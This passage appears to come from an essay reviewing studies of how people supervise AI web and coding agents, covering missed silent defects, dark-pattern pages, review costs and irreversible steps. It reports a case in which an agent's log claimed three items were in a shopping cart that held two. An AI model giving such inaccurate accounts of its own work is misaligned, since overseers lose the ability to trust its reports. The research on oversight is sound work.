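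The study of silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues also separates recognition from repair, which the drone experiments could not do. Of the 43 defects that participants left unresolved, they never recognised 39, and they recognised but failed to repair the other four. Recognition was the main obstacle, at least when people could edit the agent's work directly.

Participants did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 tasks, but misread it in five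 of those.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers similarly treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct. This saves them a lot of reading and works when the tests cover what matters.

After Dissanayake's participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% on the next three. They checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. The feedback may have helped, though practice could also explain part of the improvement. Programming skill also mattered, with beginners resolving 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents often does not seem to teach people how to supervise them.

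All these participants knew that their job was to judge the result, and half the answers in the later web study were wrong. Several said they would check less carefully in everyday life, where people probably catch a smaller share of equally subtle errors. The web agent ran on GPT-4o and then GPT-5. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, so people can reasonably start out less suspicious of them.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages with manipulative designs, such as those that steer a customer into an unwanted choice. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the design when they supervised an agent live, largely because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's path and lost sight of the rest of the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often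 missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

Stopping an agent at every surprise takes time, and so does reviewing its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach 76% reliability. Presumably the second system's mistakes were easier to single out for review.

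### How these agents differ from the synthetic pilot

The drone pilot wrote stiffly and never confirmed that it had understood. A present-day agent writes fluently whether its work is right or wrong, so its prose gives little warning of a plausible mistake. But fluency should make garbled output easier to detect, because a stray Thai word stands out in good English. It should also make repair easier, because a person can explain a correction in ordinary language and the agent is much more likely to understand it than the drone pilot, which needed to be given the same figure three times.

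The photographer was at the screen when the pilot turned away, whereas many people want to leave an agent running unattended. Eight of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to do other work while the agent ran and review the result later, although one found it hard to go back after missing a crucial point. Reviewing later should delay the detection of faults, sometimes until after the agent has done something irreversible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites an earlier survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. But even a short run can include an irreversible step, such as submitting a form.

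Long tasks leave long records, which should make faults easier to detect eventually. Nobody could go back and catch an early departure once the mission was over, but Anthropic found the January incident seven months later. But the record has to show what the agent did, and an agent's own account may not. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study asked for a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

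Drone teams faced a similar problem only in the hijacking, when the flight display contradicted the pilot's messages. For a web agent, the browser window is the equivalent of the flight display. A person can catch the mistake in seconds by looking at the shopping cart, but has no independent evidence when reading only the agent's log.

Someone who distrusts a web or coding agent can often stop it and do the job by hand, whereas drone teams could not take over from the pilot. Distrust should therefore help more with these agents, provided it arises before the agent has finished.
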